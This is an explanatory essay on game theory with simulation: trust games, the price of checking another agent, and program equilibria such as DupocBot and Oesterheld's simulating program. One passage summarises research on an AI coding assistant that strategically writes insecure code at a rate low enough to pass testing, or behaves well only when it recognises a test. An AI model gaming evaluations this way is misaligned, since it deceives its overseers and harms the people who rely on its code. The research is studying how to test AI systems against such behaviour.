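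In one of Demski's examples, an agent's creator wants it to plant flowers and will run it only if it would predictably do so. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it takes its existence for granted, it has no reason to plant any, so it would have to choose its policy before inferring that it exists.

An agent that searches for proofs may have no good time to stop reasoning and decide. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, the agent would have to stop early enough to prove that the predictor could still follow its reasoning, but late enough to have proved that the predictor's methods were sound. It is very unlikely to manage both. A logical inductor has a better chance, because it can learn to trust a predictor's methods from experience without proving them sound.

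Even a well-timed policy commits the agent to what it chose when it knew least, unless the policy allows for revision. Demski suggested adding more stages, in which a very brief reasoner decides how a slightly longer one will choose the policy, but somebody would still have to decide how much power to give the earliest stage. He is also fairly sure that policy selection fails in a puzzle where a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. Because of Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs, the agent eventually concludes that it should never cross, and choosing the policy earlier only delays that conclusion.

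### Learning to be predictable

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, later discussed whether an agent could learn when to decide early, in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). They considered an agent that repeatedly meets a much slower predictor. Kosoy expected the agent to learn to take one box if the predictor learned from its past choices, because the agent would find that one-boxing for long enough got the box filled. If the predictor only analysed the agent's code and ignored its choices, she expected the agent to end up taking both boxes.

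Demski objected that an agent might care too little about later rounds for this to work. With Newcomb's payoffs, an agent that takes both boxes when both are full gains an extra $1,000 now. If doing so loses it $1 million in the next round, it comes out ahead only if it values next round's money at less than about a thousandth of this round's. Few agents are that impatient, but an agent that knows it is facing its last predictor has no later winnings to lose. If everyone can see the last round coming, the incentive to take one box also weakens in the round before, and so on back through the earlier rounds.

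Kosoy replied that an agent with such priorities should take both boxes. Demski thought it could do better if the predictor could study its code before the first round, because an agent that would predictably take one box would earn more even in that round. Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be right the first time about a much more powerful agent, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite.

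Programmers and logicians call this diagonalising against a prediction. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) discusses an agent that takes both boxes if it predicts that the predictor will expect it to take one. A reader asked whether the predictor would then expect it to take both. Demski gave Kosoy a similar answer. The agent could make itself unpredictable, but it would gain nothing by doing so here, so the predictor has no reason to expect this.

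Demski then suggested that the agent could decide early in its deliberation, while the slower predictor could still see the decision, and go on refining its beliefs afterwards. To learn when this helps, the agent could start by practising on smaller problems of the same kind, and might notice that agents in some of them do better by deciding early. Demski accepted that if the agent noticed this too late, it should probably take both boxes.

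Kosoy thought this "sort of reasonable" and sketched how a learning agent might do it. The agent and the predictor play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate the agent. It cooperates if it expects the agent to cooperate. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to copy, in which case the predictor might, for example, defect. The agent can learn from experience that the predictor will cooperate if the agent avoids such programs and cooperates. If the predictor cannot be exploited, the agent can do no better than this, so it settles on cooperating.

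In this sketch, the agent only has to learn that some calculations lead the other player not to cooperate. It does not have to work out the right moment to decide. But it must be able to believe that merely running a program can affect the outside world, which many models of decision-making rule out. Kosoy's argument also relies on repeated play, so it is less useful when the agent will meet a stranger only once. Neither of them offered a full proof or an experiment.

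They also disagreed about how much weight an agent should give a slow predictor. Kosoy once joked about a "predictor" whose only instruction is to defect, with a comment in its code claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. No agent should change its behaviour because of such a program. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to matter. An agent should make itself easy to simulate only for a predictor whose action will depend on the simulation's result.

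### What the start of a simulation can show

A checking agent that sees an early decision still has to judge whether it will last. Suppose Bobble's assistant will act at step 1,000,000, and Alice can run it for only 10,000 steps. At step 1,000, she sees it record a decision to cooperate. She needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the assistant will not reverse the decision before it acts.

She learns very little from her trial run about how likely that is. A dishonest Bobble could write a program that records a decision to cooperate, does harmless calculations for 10,000 steps and then decides to steal. Even an honestly written assistant could end up stealing, because if it keeps comparing its options, it will notice at some point that it has the money and that stealing would pay more. The same problem arises with the hitchhiker, who has the whole drive into town to reconsider. A partial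 simulation shows only how an agent's reasoning starts, so an early decision is convincing only if nothing the agent thinks of later can overturn it.

The limited predictor avoids this doubt because it counts only finished decisions. An agent that takes one box within N steps has stopped running, so it cannot reconsider. Bobble's assistant could do something similar by issuing an irrevocable order to pay Alice her $125,000 as soon as the venture has paid out, and then shutting down. Alice would see all of its reasoning in her trial run. This works only if an agent can act, or bind itself to act, before the temptation arises.

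If the assistant has to keep thinking, perhaps to decide how to invest Alice's money, Bobble could instead fix its policy at the start. The payment code would follow that policy and ignore everything else the assistant worked out. But a trial run of 10,000 steps can't rule out that step 500,000 rewrites the policy, so Alice's programmer would have to read the code and establish that no later step can change the policy. The programmer would also have to check the policy's content, because a fixed policy could still be "cooperate unless further thought suggests something better", which would let the assistant steal.

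If Alice can't have the code read, she can do what the limited predictor does and reject any assistant that hasn't finished by step 10,000. This protects her from a thief who is stalling, but she also turns away honest assistants that think slowly. Each time, she and the firm both lose the $25,000 they could have earned.

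## Paying to simulate the other party

Even if Bobble's assistant decides quickly enough for Alice to simulate it in full, someone has to do the work. Kovařík and colleagues suppose that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to do it. They assume that the simulation reveals exactly what the assistant will do, and that the assistant cannot tell whether Alice has simulated it, or at least cannot react if she has. Bobble has to choose the assistant's instructions without knowing whether Alice will pay.

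If Alice simulates, she trusts an assistant that cooperates and walks out on one that defects. This adds one row to the original table, again in thousands of dollars with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

### Solving the game

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting the 7 she pays to simulate. If she always trusted Bobble without simulating, Bobble would always defect. They can only do business in an equilibrium where each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between two actions.

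Let d be the probability that Bobble defects and c the price of a simulation. Alice's expected payoff is 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − d) − c = 25 − 25d − c if she simulates. These are equal when 100d = c, so Bobble must defect with probability c/100, which is 7/100 at a price of 7.

Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. It is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and simulates with probability 5/6.

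Alice's expected payoff is then 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25 and Bobble's is 25, whereas both got nothing in the original game. Bobble robs her just over 1 per cent of the time, when it defects and she does not simulate.

In general, Alice expects 25 − 1.25c, which falls to zero when c is 20. At any higher price she would rather walk out, so this equilibrium disappears.

### Why some defection survives

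If Alice were certain that Bobble would cooperate, she would learn nothing from a simulation and would not pay even a dollar for it. Bobble must therefore defect often enough to make simulation worth its price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, if a player simulates some of the time but not always, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. In the trust game, a simulation saves Alice 100 whenever Bobble would have robbed her, so it is worth 7 to her if Bobble defects 7 times in 100.

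Alice's doubt can also come from other firms like Bobble. If a few of them always steal, customers have a reason to check, and this can keep the rest honest. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that people are almost never completely certain what someone else has done until they look. Suppose 10 per cent of firms like Bobble steal whatever the incentives, and Alice cannot tell which ones. A simulation is then worth at least 10 to her, so at a price of 7 she always simulates, and every firm that responds to incentives always cooperates.

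### Why cheaper simulation is not used more often

One might expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls, but in this equilibrium she does not.

| Price of a simulation | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |

Alice's odds must keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the price of a simulation does not affect Bobble's payoffs. Her odds therefore stay the same when the price changes, while Bobble's defection rate rises and falls with it. Kovařík and colleagues show that equilibria in all such games follow this pattern, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibria change abruptly. In the trust game, one of these changes happens at a price of 20.

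By the same reasoning, a bond too small to deter theft on its own lets Alice simulate less often but makes neither party better off. Suppose Bobble posts a bond of 100. Stealing from a customer who trusts blindly now earns only 50, so Alice can trust blindly half the time. But Bobble still defects 7 per cent of the time, and both parties' expected payoffs are unchanged.

### Why Alice may still walk out

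The original outcome, in which Alice walks out and Bobble would have defected, remains an equilibrium at any price, even if simulation is free. If Alice is sure Bobble will defect, she has no reason to pay for a simulation that will only confirm it. If Bobble is sure she will walk out without simulating, it has no reason to cooperate.

Bobble doesn't have to defect every time. When Alice would otherwise walk out, a simulation gains her 25 if it shows that the assistant is honest, so she will pay at most 25 times the probability that it is. At a price of 7, she walks out if Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, and at a price of 1 the threshold rises to 96 per cent. If someone paid her any amount to simulate, she would always do it and Bobble would always cooperate, as in the Stackelberg game.

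A small change would be enough to get Bobble out of this trap. Bobble loses nothing by cooperating while Alice is walking out, and it should start to cooperate if it thinks she is more than five times as likely to simulate as to trust blindly.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar trap in a model where AI developers and users interact repeatedly and copy whichever strategies earn the most. Safe products cost developers more to make, while unsafe ones incur a penalty. Users can adopt a product without checking, refuse it, or pay to check the developer's past behaviour. Some users check every round, and others check only occasionally once a developer has earned their trust.

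These populations settle into one of three states: users reject products that are all unsafe, widely adopt unsafe products, or widely adopt safe ones. The safe state requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, because otherwise a developer whose users never check would earn more by making unsafe products. Checking must also be cheap enough that users do it at least occasionally. Users who check can drop an unsafe developer after one bad round, so they risk less by trying a new developer.

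### When lack of trust is the only obstacle

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help in a class of games like Alice and Bobble's, which they call generalised trust games. A game is in this class if both players would do better than in any of its equilibria when the player who might be simulated could publicly commit to a single action. The theorem also requires that when the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, the other player gets the same payoff from each. Under these conditions, whenever simulation is cheap enough, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that involves some simulation and is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game.

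The proof builds this equilibrium in much the same way as in the trust game:

1. Take the action that the committing agent would choose if it could commit in full view, and the checking agent's best reply to it. For Bobble and Alice, these are cooperating and trusting.
2. This pair cannot be an equilibrium of the original game, because both players prefer it to all of those. The checking agent is already giving her best reply, so the committing agent must have some tempting deviation, such as theft.
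3. Let the committing agent deviate just often enough to make simulation worth its price, and let the checking agent simulate just often enough to make the deviation no better than keeping faith.
4. As the price approaches zero, so does the rate of deviation, and both players' payoffs approach what they would get if the commitment were visible.

The theorem shows that a better equilibrium exists, but the players may still be stuck in the old one. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can decide, for every game, whether simulation offers both players an improvement, as it does in the trust game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. If simulation is cheap and no two payoffs are equal, however, a computer can find all the equilibria quickly.

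### Games in which simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and simulation can only help the simulator. Suppose one player picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and the other tries to guess it. The guesser wins 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so she loses 0.8 a round on average. If she can simulate her opponent for 0.5 a round, she wins every time and keeps 0.5 after paying for the simulation. Her opponent now loses 1 every round and would be better off if she couldn't simulate him.

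Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and she can choose not to use it. Kovařík and colleagues show this with the following commitment game, in which the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Other player picks left | Other player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better by picking left, so the simulator picks down and gets 2. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which she always simulates. The other player knows that she will answer left with down, which gives him 1, and right with up, which gives him 2. So he picks right, and she gets only 1.

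Declining to simulate does not help her once he has picked right, because the most she can then get is 1, and picking down would get her nothing. She would need to convince him beforehand that she won't look, but if there is any chance that he will pick right, looking for free is better than picking down blindly. Because she has access to his decision procedure, he becomes a Stackelberg leader, and in this game she is better off when he cannot lead.

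In other games, simulation prevents a deal that both players want. Suppose one entrepreneur invites another to join a start-up that will earn them 100 each. The partner will keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If she guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and he loses 10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to prison, which is worth −999 to her. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she would not try, and he can safely join her. But if simulating his choice of password costs her less than 100, she gains by simulating it and robbing him. He foresees this and refuses to join, so neither of them earns the 100.

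An intermediate price of simulation is sometimes best for both players. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password game with an unfair guessing game, in which Alice wins 150 from Bob if she guesses his number and otherwise loses 150 to him. Either player can refuse to play. If Alice agrees, Bob secretly chooses between the guessing game and the joint project, which pays them 100 each unless she steals his share.

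| Price of a simulation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Free | Alice could win the guessing game and rob Bob in the project, so he refuses to play. |
| 101 | Bob nearly always chooses the project. Alice simulates a quarter of the time. She expects almost 100 and he expects about 75. |
| Too high to be worth paying | Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice refuses to play. |

If a simulation costs 101, Alice would pay more for the password than the 100 she could steal with it, so the theft alone does not justify simulating. But in the guessing game, a simulation could turn a loss of 150 into a gain of 150, so even a small chance that Bob will choose that game gives her a reason to simulate.

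### Learning only the odds

When an assistant chooses at random, Alice can predict its choice only if she can also predict its source of randomness. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study a simulator who learns how likely a program is to choose each action, but not which one it will choose.

They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If a robot picks each move with probability one-third, using unpredictable randomness, simulating it reveals only those odds, which don't help the simulator. If the robot's owner instead chooses at random among three robots that each always play the same move, the simulator learns which move is coming and wins. Simulation reveals the result of a random choice between programs, but not the result of randomness inside a program.

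In the trust game, this removes everything that simulation had gained:

1. Suppose Bobble is about to submit an assistant that always cooperates. It would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because Alice would still trust that assistant after simulating it.
2. Bobble can go on lowering the odds to 85.6 per cent, at which Alice only just recovers the 7 she paid.
3. By the time she sees the odds, she has already spent the 7, so she will trust any assistant that gives her a positive expected gain. Bobble can therefore go down to 80 per cent.
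4. At 80 per cent, trusting the assistant is worth nothing to Alice, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation. She walks out, as in the original game.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that whenever the committing agent sees the checking agent's move before acting, learning the odds cannot produce an equilibrium that is better for both players. The committing agent can be just generous enough after the move it wants and as harsh as possible after any other. This reduces the checking agent's payoff to what she could have guaranteed herself without simulating. Bobble is in this position because the assistant decides whether to steal after Alice has handed over her savings.

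Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a safer way to trust. In this version of the game, which has slightly different payoffs, she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks, and the assistant cannot tell whether she has.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

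Bobble can no longer lower its odds of cooperating to the point where Alice is about to walk out. If it cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she will switch to partial trust, which is worse for Bobble. At 88 per cent, full trust is still worth about 5.9 to her, which leaves room to pay for a simulation.

Suppose a simulation costs 2. In equilibrium, Bobble submits the 88 per cent assistant 92 per cent of the time and otherwise submits one that always steals. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and Bobble's is about 17.2.

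The safer option must offer Alice a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here, she risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, and 100 to gain 20 with full trust. Entrusting Bobble with half her savings would not help, because it would halve both the gain and the loss.

Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose they can choose between two ventures that both require trust. Each player prefers a different venture, but both do badly if they choose different ones. The committing agent usually submits a program that goes to the checking agent's favourite venture, but sometimes submits one that goes to its own. Simulating the program is then worth paying for, because it shows the checking agent which venture to join.

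This weaker kind of simulation also preserves privacy. If the entrepreneur's partner picks his password with a random number generator, simulating him shows only that every password is equally likely, so he can safely join her. More accurate simulation is not always better, even for the simulator. In some games, both players gain if she can learn the odds of each action, but not if she can learn the exact action.

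### Estimating the odds from test runs

Alice may not be able to read the odds directly, but she can run the assistant many times and watch what it does. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a company that tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. If it passes, the company will use it 10,000 times.

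An assistant that wrote insecure code 1 per cent of the time, regardless of the tests, would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing all 1,000 of them. But an assistant might choose its rate strategically. If it cannot tell tests from real use and gains only from insecure code it writes after release, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It would then pass all the tests about 37 per cent of the time and, if it did, go on to write about ten pieces of insecure code. With 10,000 tests, it would misbehave a tenth as often and still pass about 37 per cent of the time, so more tests would limit the damage without making the company more likely to catch it.

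The same model gives a much better result when the agent also profits from honesty. Suppose Alice always runs Bobble's assistant a fixed number of times and trusts it only if it cooperates every time. If she runs it once, Bobble does best with an assistant that cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which is too unreliable for her to trust. If she runs it five times, Bobble does best with an assistant that always cooperates. The number of runs needed is the extra 125 that Bobble would gain by stealing, divided by the 25 it earns honestly. Alice would need far more runs if Bobble earned little from honest dealing, and no number would be enough if it earned nothing.

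These five runs keep Bobble honest only if it expects Alice to carry them out. If each run costs her money and she knows that Bobble now always cooperates, she will be tempted to skip them. A law or company rule that required the tests would remove the temptation. Alice would also learn nothing from the tests if the assistant could recognise them and behave well only then.

### When to make simulation easier

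Bobble's expected payoff can rise from 0 to 25 if it brings the price of a simulation below 20, so it may gain by paying part of the price. Suppose a simulation costs 30 and Bobble pays 12 whenever Alice simulates. Alice then pays 18, which is low enough for the cooperative equilibrium. She simulates five times in six, so Bobble pays 10 on average and keeps 15, while Alice's expected payoff is 2.5. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues warn that a customer given such a subsidy would be tempted to check carelessly and keep some of the money.

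In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble has no direct reason to lower the price further, since it expects 25 at every price below 20. But a lower price helps it win over suspicious customers. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that Bobble is honest will pay at most 2.5 to find out. A firm with a bad reputation therefore needs to be much cheaper to check than one that most people partly trust.

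An agent should not make itself easier to simulate if the other party would use the simulation to exploit it, as in the guessing and password games. In the commitment game, an agent gains by making itself easy to simulate, but the simulator loses. She may therefore refuse even free access to the agent's decision procedure, if she can show that she has refused.

An agent may also need to be predictable in some ways and unpredictable in others. If Alice can learn only the odds of theft, Bobble would gain by giving up its power to randomise that decision. Without random numbers for it, the assistant would either always steal or never steal, and a simulation would show her which. The assistant should still choose its passwords at random, so Bobble would need to keep the two parts of the program separate and let Alice's programmer confirm that no random numbers reach the decision about her money.

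## Agents that check each other

In the trust game, only Alice needs to check, because Bobble's assistant acts after she hands over her money. When two agents act at the same time, each has to trust the other. If both are programs that can read each other's code, each can both commit and check.

Researchers usually study this in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Here the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, with the row player's first:

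| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so in the ordinary game both defect and get 1 each. In the program version, each player submits a program without seeing the other's. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

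### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the concept of program equilibrium to J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988, although R. Preston McAfee had described the same kind of program in 1984. Moshe Tennenholtz named it in 2004. Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz all used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1.

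Tennenholtz proved that comparing texts can support many other agreements. Each player submits a program that carries out the agreed plan if the texts match and punishes the other player if they don't. According to the summary in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), an outcome is possible if the players can reach it by choosing independently and it gives each of them at least as much as they could secure while the others punished them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting.

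Some of these agreements are unfair. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan discusses one in which the first player always cooperates and the second does so only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first expects 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player has no reason to submit a different program, because it would then earn only 1. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to agree on how to share the gains.

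Comparing texts is also fragile. Two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra space, or if one says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other says "if they match, cooperate; otherwise defect". The players could agree on the exact text beforehand, but this gets harder as the programs get longer, and people who write their programs separately are very unlikely to produce identical ones.

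Filan entered a tournament for such programs in which many entrants searched the other program for text that meant "I will cooperate with you". A program can contain that text and defect anyway, so the text is cheap talk. Oesterheld thought the winner of an earlier tournament had done that.

### Simulation without an endless loop

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how the code is written. The obvious design is to run the other program and copy its choice. This works if only one player uses it, since the other then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if both use it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

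Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple cure. His program has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program's play against this one and copy its choice.

When two of these programs meet, each simulated copy has a chance ε of stopping at the first step. The probability that the chain of simulations reaches length n is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain is certain to end. The last copy cooperates, the copy that ran it does the same, and so on back to the real program, so both players always cooperate.

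To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose a rival submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Its cooperation is worth 2 to the rival, whatever the rival does, and the rival gains another 1 by defecting. The rival's expected payoff is

2[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

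If ε is below ½, the rival's payoff rises with p, so the rival does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is exactly ½, the rival gets 2 whatever it does. Above ½, Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally so often that the rival does better to defect. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which make the other player's cooperation worth 3 and raise the limit to ⅔.

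A smaller ε gives less away to defectors but makes the programs run for longer. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε.

| ε | Average number of simulations | Payoff to a rival that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1.002 |

Filan thought the long chains were wasteful, since every copy ends up cooperating. Oesterheld replied that software could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work. A simulation of a program that never finishes would never finish either, so the players also need a rule for such programs, such as counting them as defectors.

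The method resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies that respond only to the last move into programs in the same way.

Like tit for tat, Oesterheld's program cooperates with a player that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Filan found this "pretty sad". Oesterheld was less sure that it is a fault, because the other player may have picked its program at random from a series. The first program in the series always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that defected against the first would lose the cooperation of the second.

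### Three players and shared random numbers

Oesterheld's program may never finish running when there are more than two players. With three, each copy that reaches the second step simulates two others, so a copy starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. When ε is below ½, this average is more than one, and the simulations may multiply forever.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which it isn't enough for a program to simulate just one of the others, chosen at random. The second and third players each choose between giving all three players 3 each and taking 8 for themselves. The first player can leave them alone or punish one of them by moving 3 from that player to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If only the second player defects, it gets 11, or 8 if the first player punishes it. It gets less than 6 only if the third player also defects and the first player punishes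 the second, which leaves the second player with 5.

The third player's program therefore has to respond to a defection by defecting. But if the first player's program simulates only the second and finds that the second defects, it can't determine whether that defection was unprovoked or a response to the third, so it can't determine which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solved this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise, it works out what every player did in each earlier round by simulating all the programs with the first few numbers removed from the list. The shared list ensures that the programs compute the same round number and that every chain of simulations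 ends at the first round. Each program also has the whole history, so it can identify who defected first.

With shared random numbers, simulation can support any outcome that gives each player strictly more than the payoff the others could hold it to. Without shared random numbers, a modified version can still support full cooperation in the three-player example, and does better than Oesterheld's original in some two-player games. But Cooper and colleagues proved that without them, no program that relies on simulation can support every outcome that comparing texts can. Exactly how much it can support is an open question.

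### Watching the same simulation

The players could also share the simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a device that simulates two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma and shows the result to both before they play for real.

A single simulation does not get agents to cooperate. Agents who have just watched one know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect. The simulated agents' choices earn nothing in themselves and cannot change what the real agents will do.

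The device works if the simulated agents also see a simulation first, and so do the agents inside that one. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a fixed chance r, say 1 per cent, of not running each new simulation. An agent that has just watched 40 nested simulations cannot tell whether it is real or in a simulation that another agent is watching.

This is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly. The real agents see exactly k nested simulations with probability r(1 − r)^k, so their expected payoff is the sum, over every k, of r(1 − r)^k times their payoff after seeing k simulations. Apart from the constant factor r, an infinitely repeated game has the same sum if each round counts for 1 − r times as much as the round before. The deepest simulation, which finishes first, corresponds to the first round.

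Cooperation is then possible for the same reason as in a repeated game. Suppose both agents cooperate unless a simulation has shown the other defecting. With probability r, an agent that defects is real and gains 1. If it is simulated, the agents watching will defect too, and its real counterpart will get 1 instead of 2. An agent therefore gains nothing on average by defecting as long as r is at most ½, the same limit as for ε in Oesterheld's program.

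The equivalence also means that the less desirable outcomes of repeated games can occur with simulation. For example, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperative partner whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, and punish the partner if it refuses to cooperate on those terms.

### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

A program can also try to prove what the other program will do, without running it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which later work calls DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Oesterheld traces the idea, first published in 2014, to unpublished work by Slepnev.

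When DupocBot faces a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, even though each has to prove what the other will prove about it, which seems to create another endless loop. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, around 95 per cent guessed, after a few minutes of discussion, that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

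The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a system of axioms can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The statement means that the system's proofs of P can be trusted. A system that could prove it for every P could therefore prove every P, including false ones. So a reliable system can prove the statement only in special cases. One such case is two DupocBots, where P is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".

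1. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Here the other program is its copy, so it cooperates if it finds a proof of P.
2. It follows from the code that if P is provable, then P is true. The system can prove this.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Both programs find the proof, so both cooperate.

The theorem's proof avoids the loop by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, the programs will cooperate." If the sentence is provable, then it is also provable that the programs cooperate, and a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true. This argument proves the sentence, so the sentence is provable and the programs cooperate.

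No real program can search through proofs of unlimited length. In 2019, Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches that stop at proofs of k characters. Two DupocBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough, and the limits don't have to be equal.

Nobody can exploit DupocBot if its axioms prove only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will. A player facing it gets at most 1 by defecting and gets 2 by cooperating in a way that DupocBot can verify, so submitting DupocBot is a best response to DupocBot.

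Oesterheld proved, again by Löb's theorem, that DupocBot and his own simulating program, which looks nothing like it, also cooperate with each other. DupocBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, and the simulating program copies DupocBot's move, which makes the proved statement true. Two players can therefore cooperate even if they use different methods and have never spoken. The exact-copy program, by contrast, defects against all the others, and they defect against it.

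DupocBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which some people see as a missed opportunity. A stricter program, PrudentBot, requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Oesterheld's simulating program cooperates with programs that always defect with probability ε, so it and PrudentBot can cooperate only if PrudentBot accepts a proof that the simulating program defects against them with probability at least 1 − ε.

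### The more generous program does worse

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It looks more generous, and it never takes advantage of a cooperator, since it defects only after proving that the other program will too. But two CupodBots with high enough limits defect against each other.

The argument is the same as before, except that P is now "CupodBot defects against its copy". Löb's theorem works equally well for good and bad outcomes, so each program ends up doing whatever it tries to prove its copy will do. Two CupodBots cooperate if their limits are too low for them to find the proof. A CupodBot that can read only ten-character proofs will even cooperate with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program defects.

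Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations may stop cooperating if they open their rules and records to each other. They may be cooperating only because neither knows enough to be sure that the other would defect. Once they know more, each may predict that the other will defect, and so defect itself. Before sharing this information, it is safer for both to adopt a policy of cooperating once they are sure that the other will.

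What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot was an open problem until 2026. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever length limit the two share. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets nothing. Their argument is short:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot will defect.
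2. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and each of the two statements into the other.
3. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have proved something false, which is impossible in a reliable system.
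5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot falls back on defecting and CupodBot on cooperating.

Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result, but they noticed that the third step can fail because an ordinary proof system doesn't have to treat the two words alike. Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system that does treat them alike, and their result holds for that system. They wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

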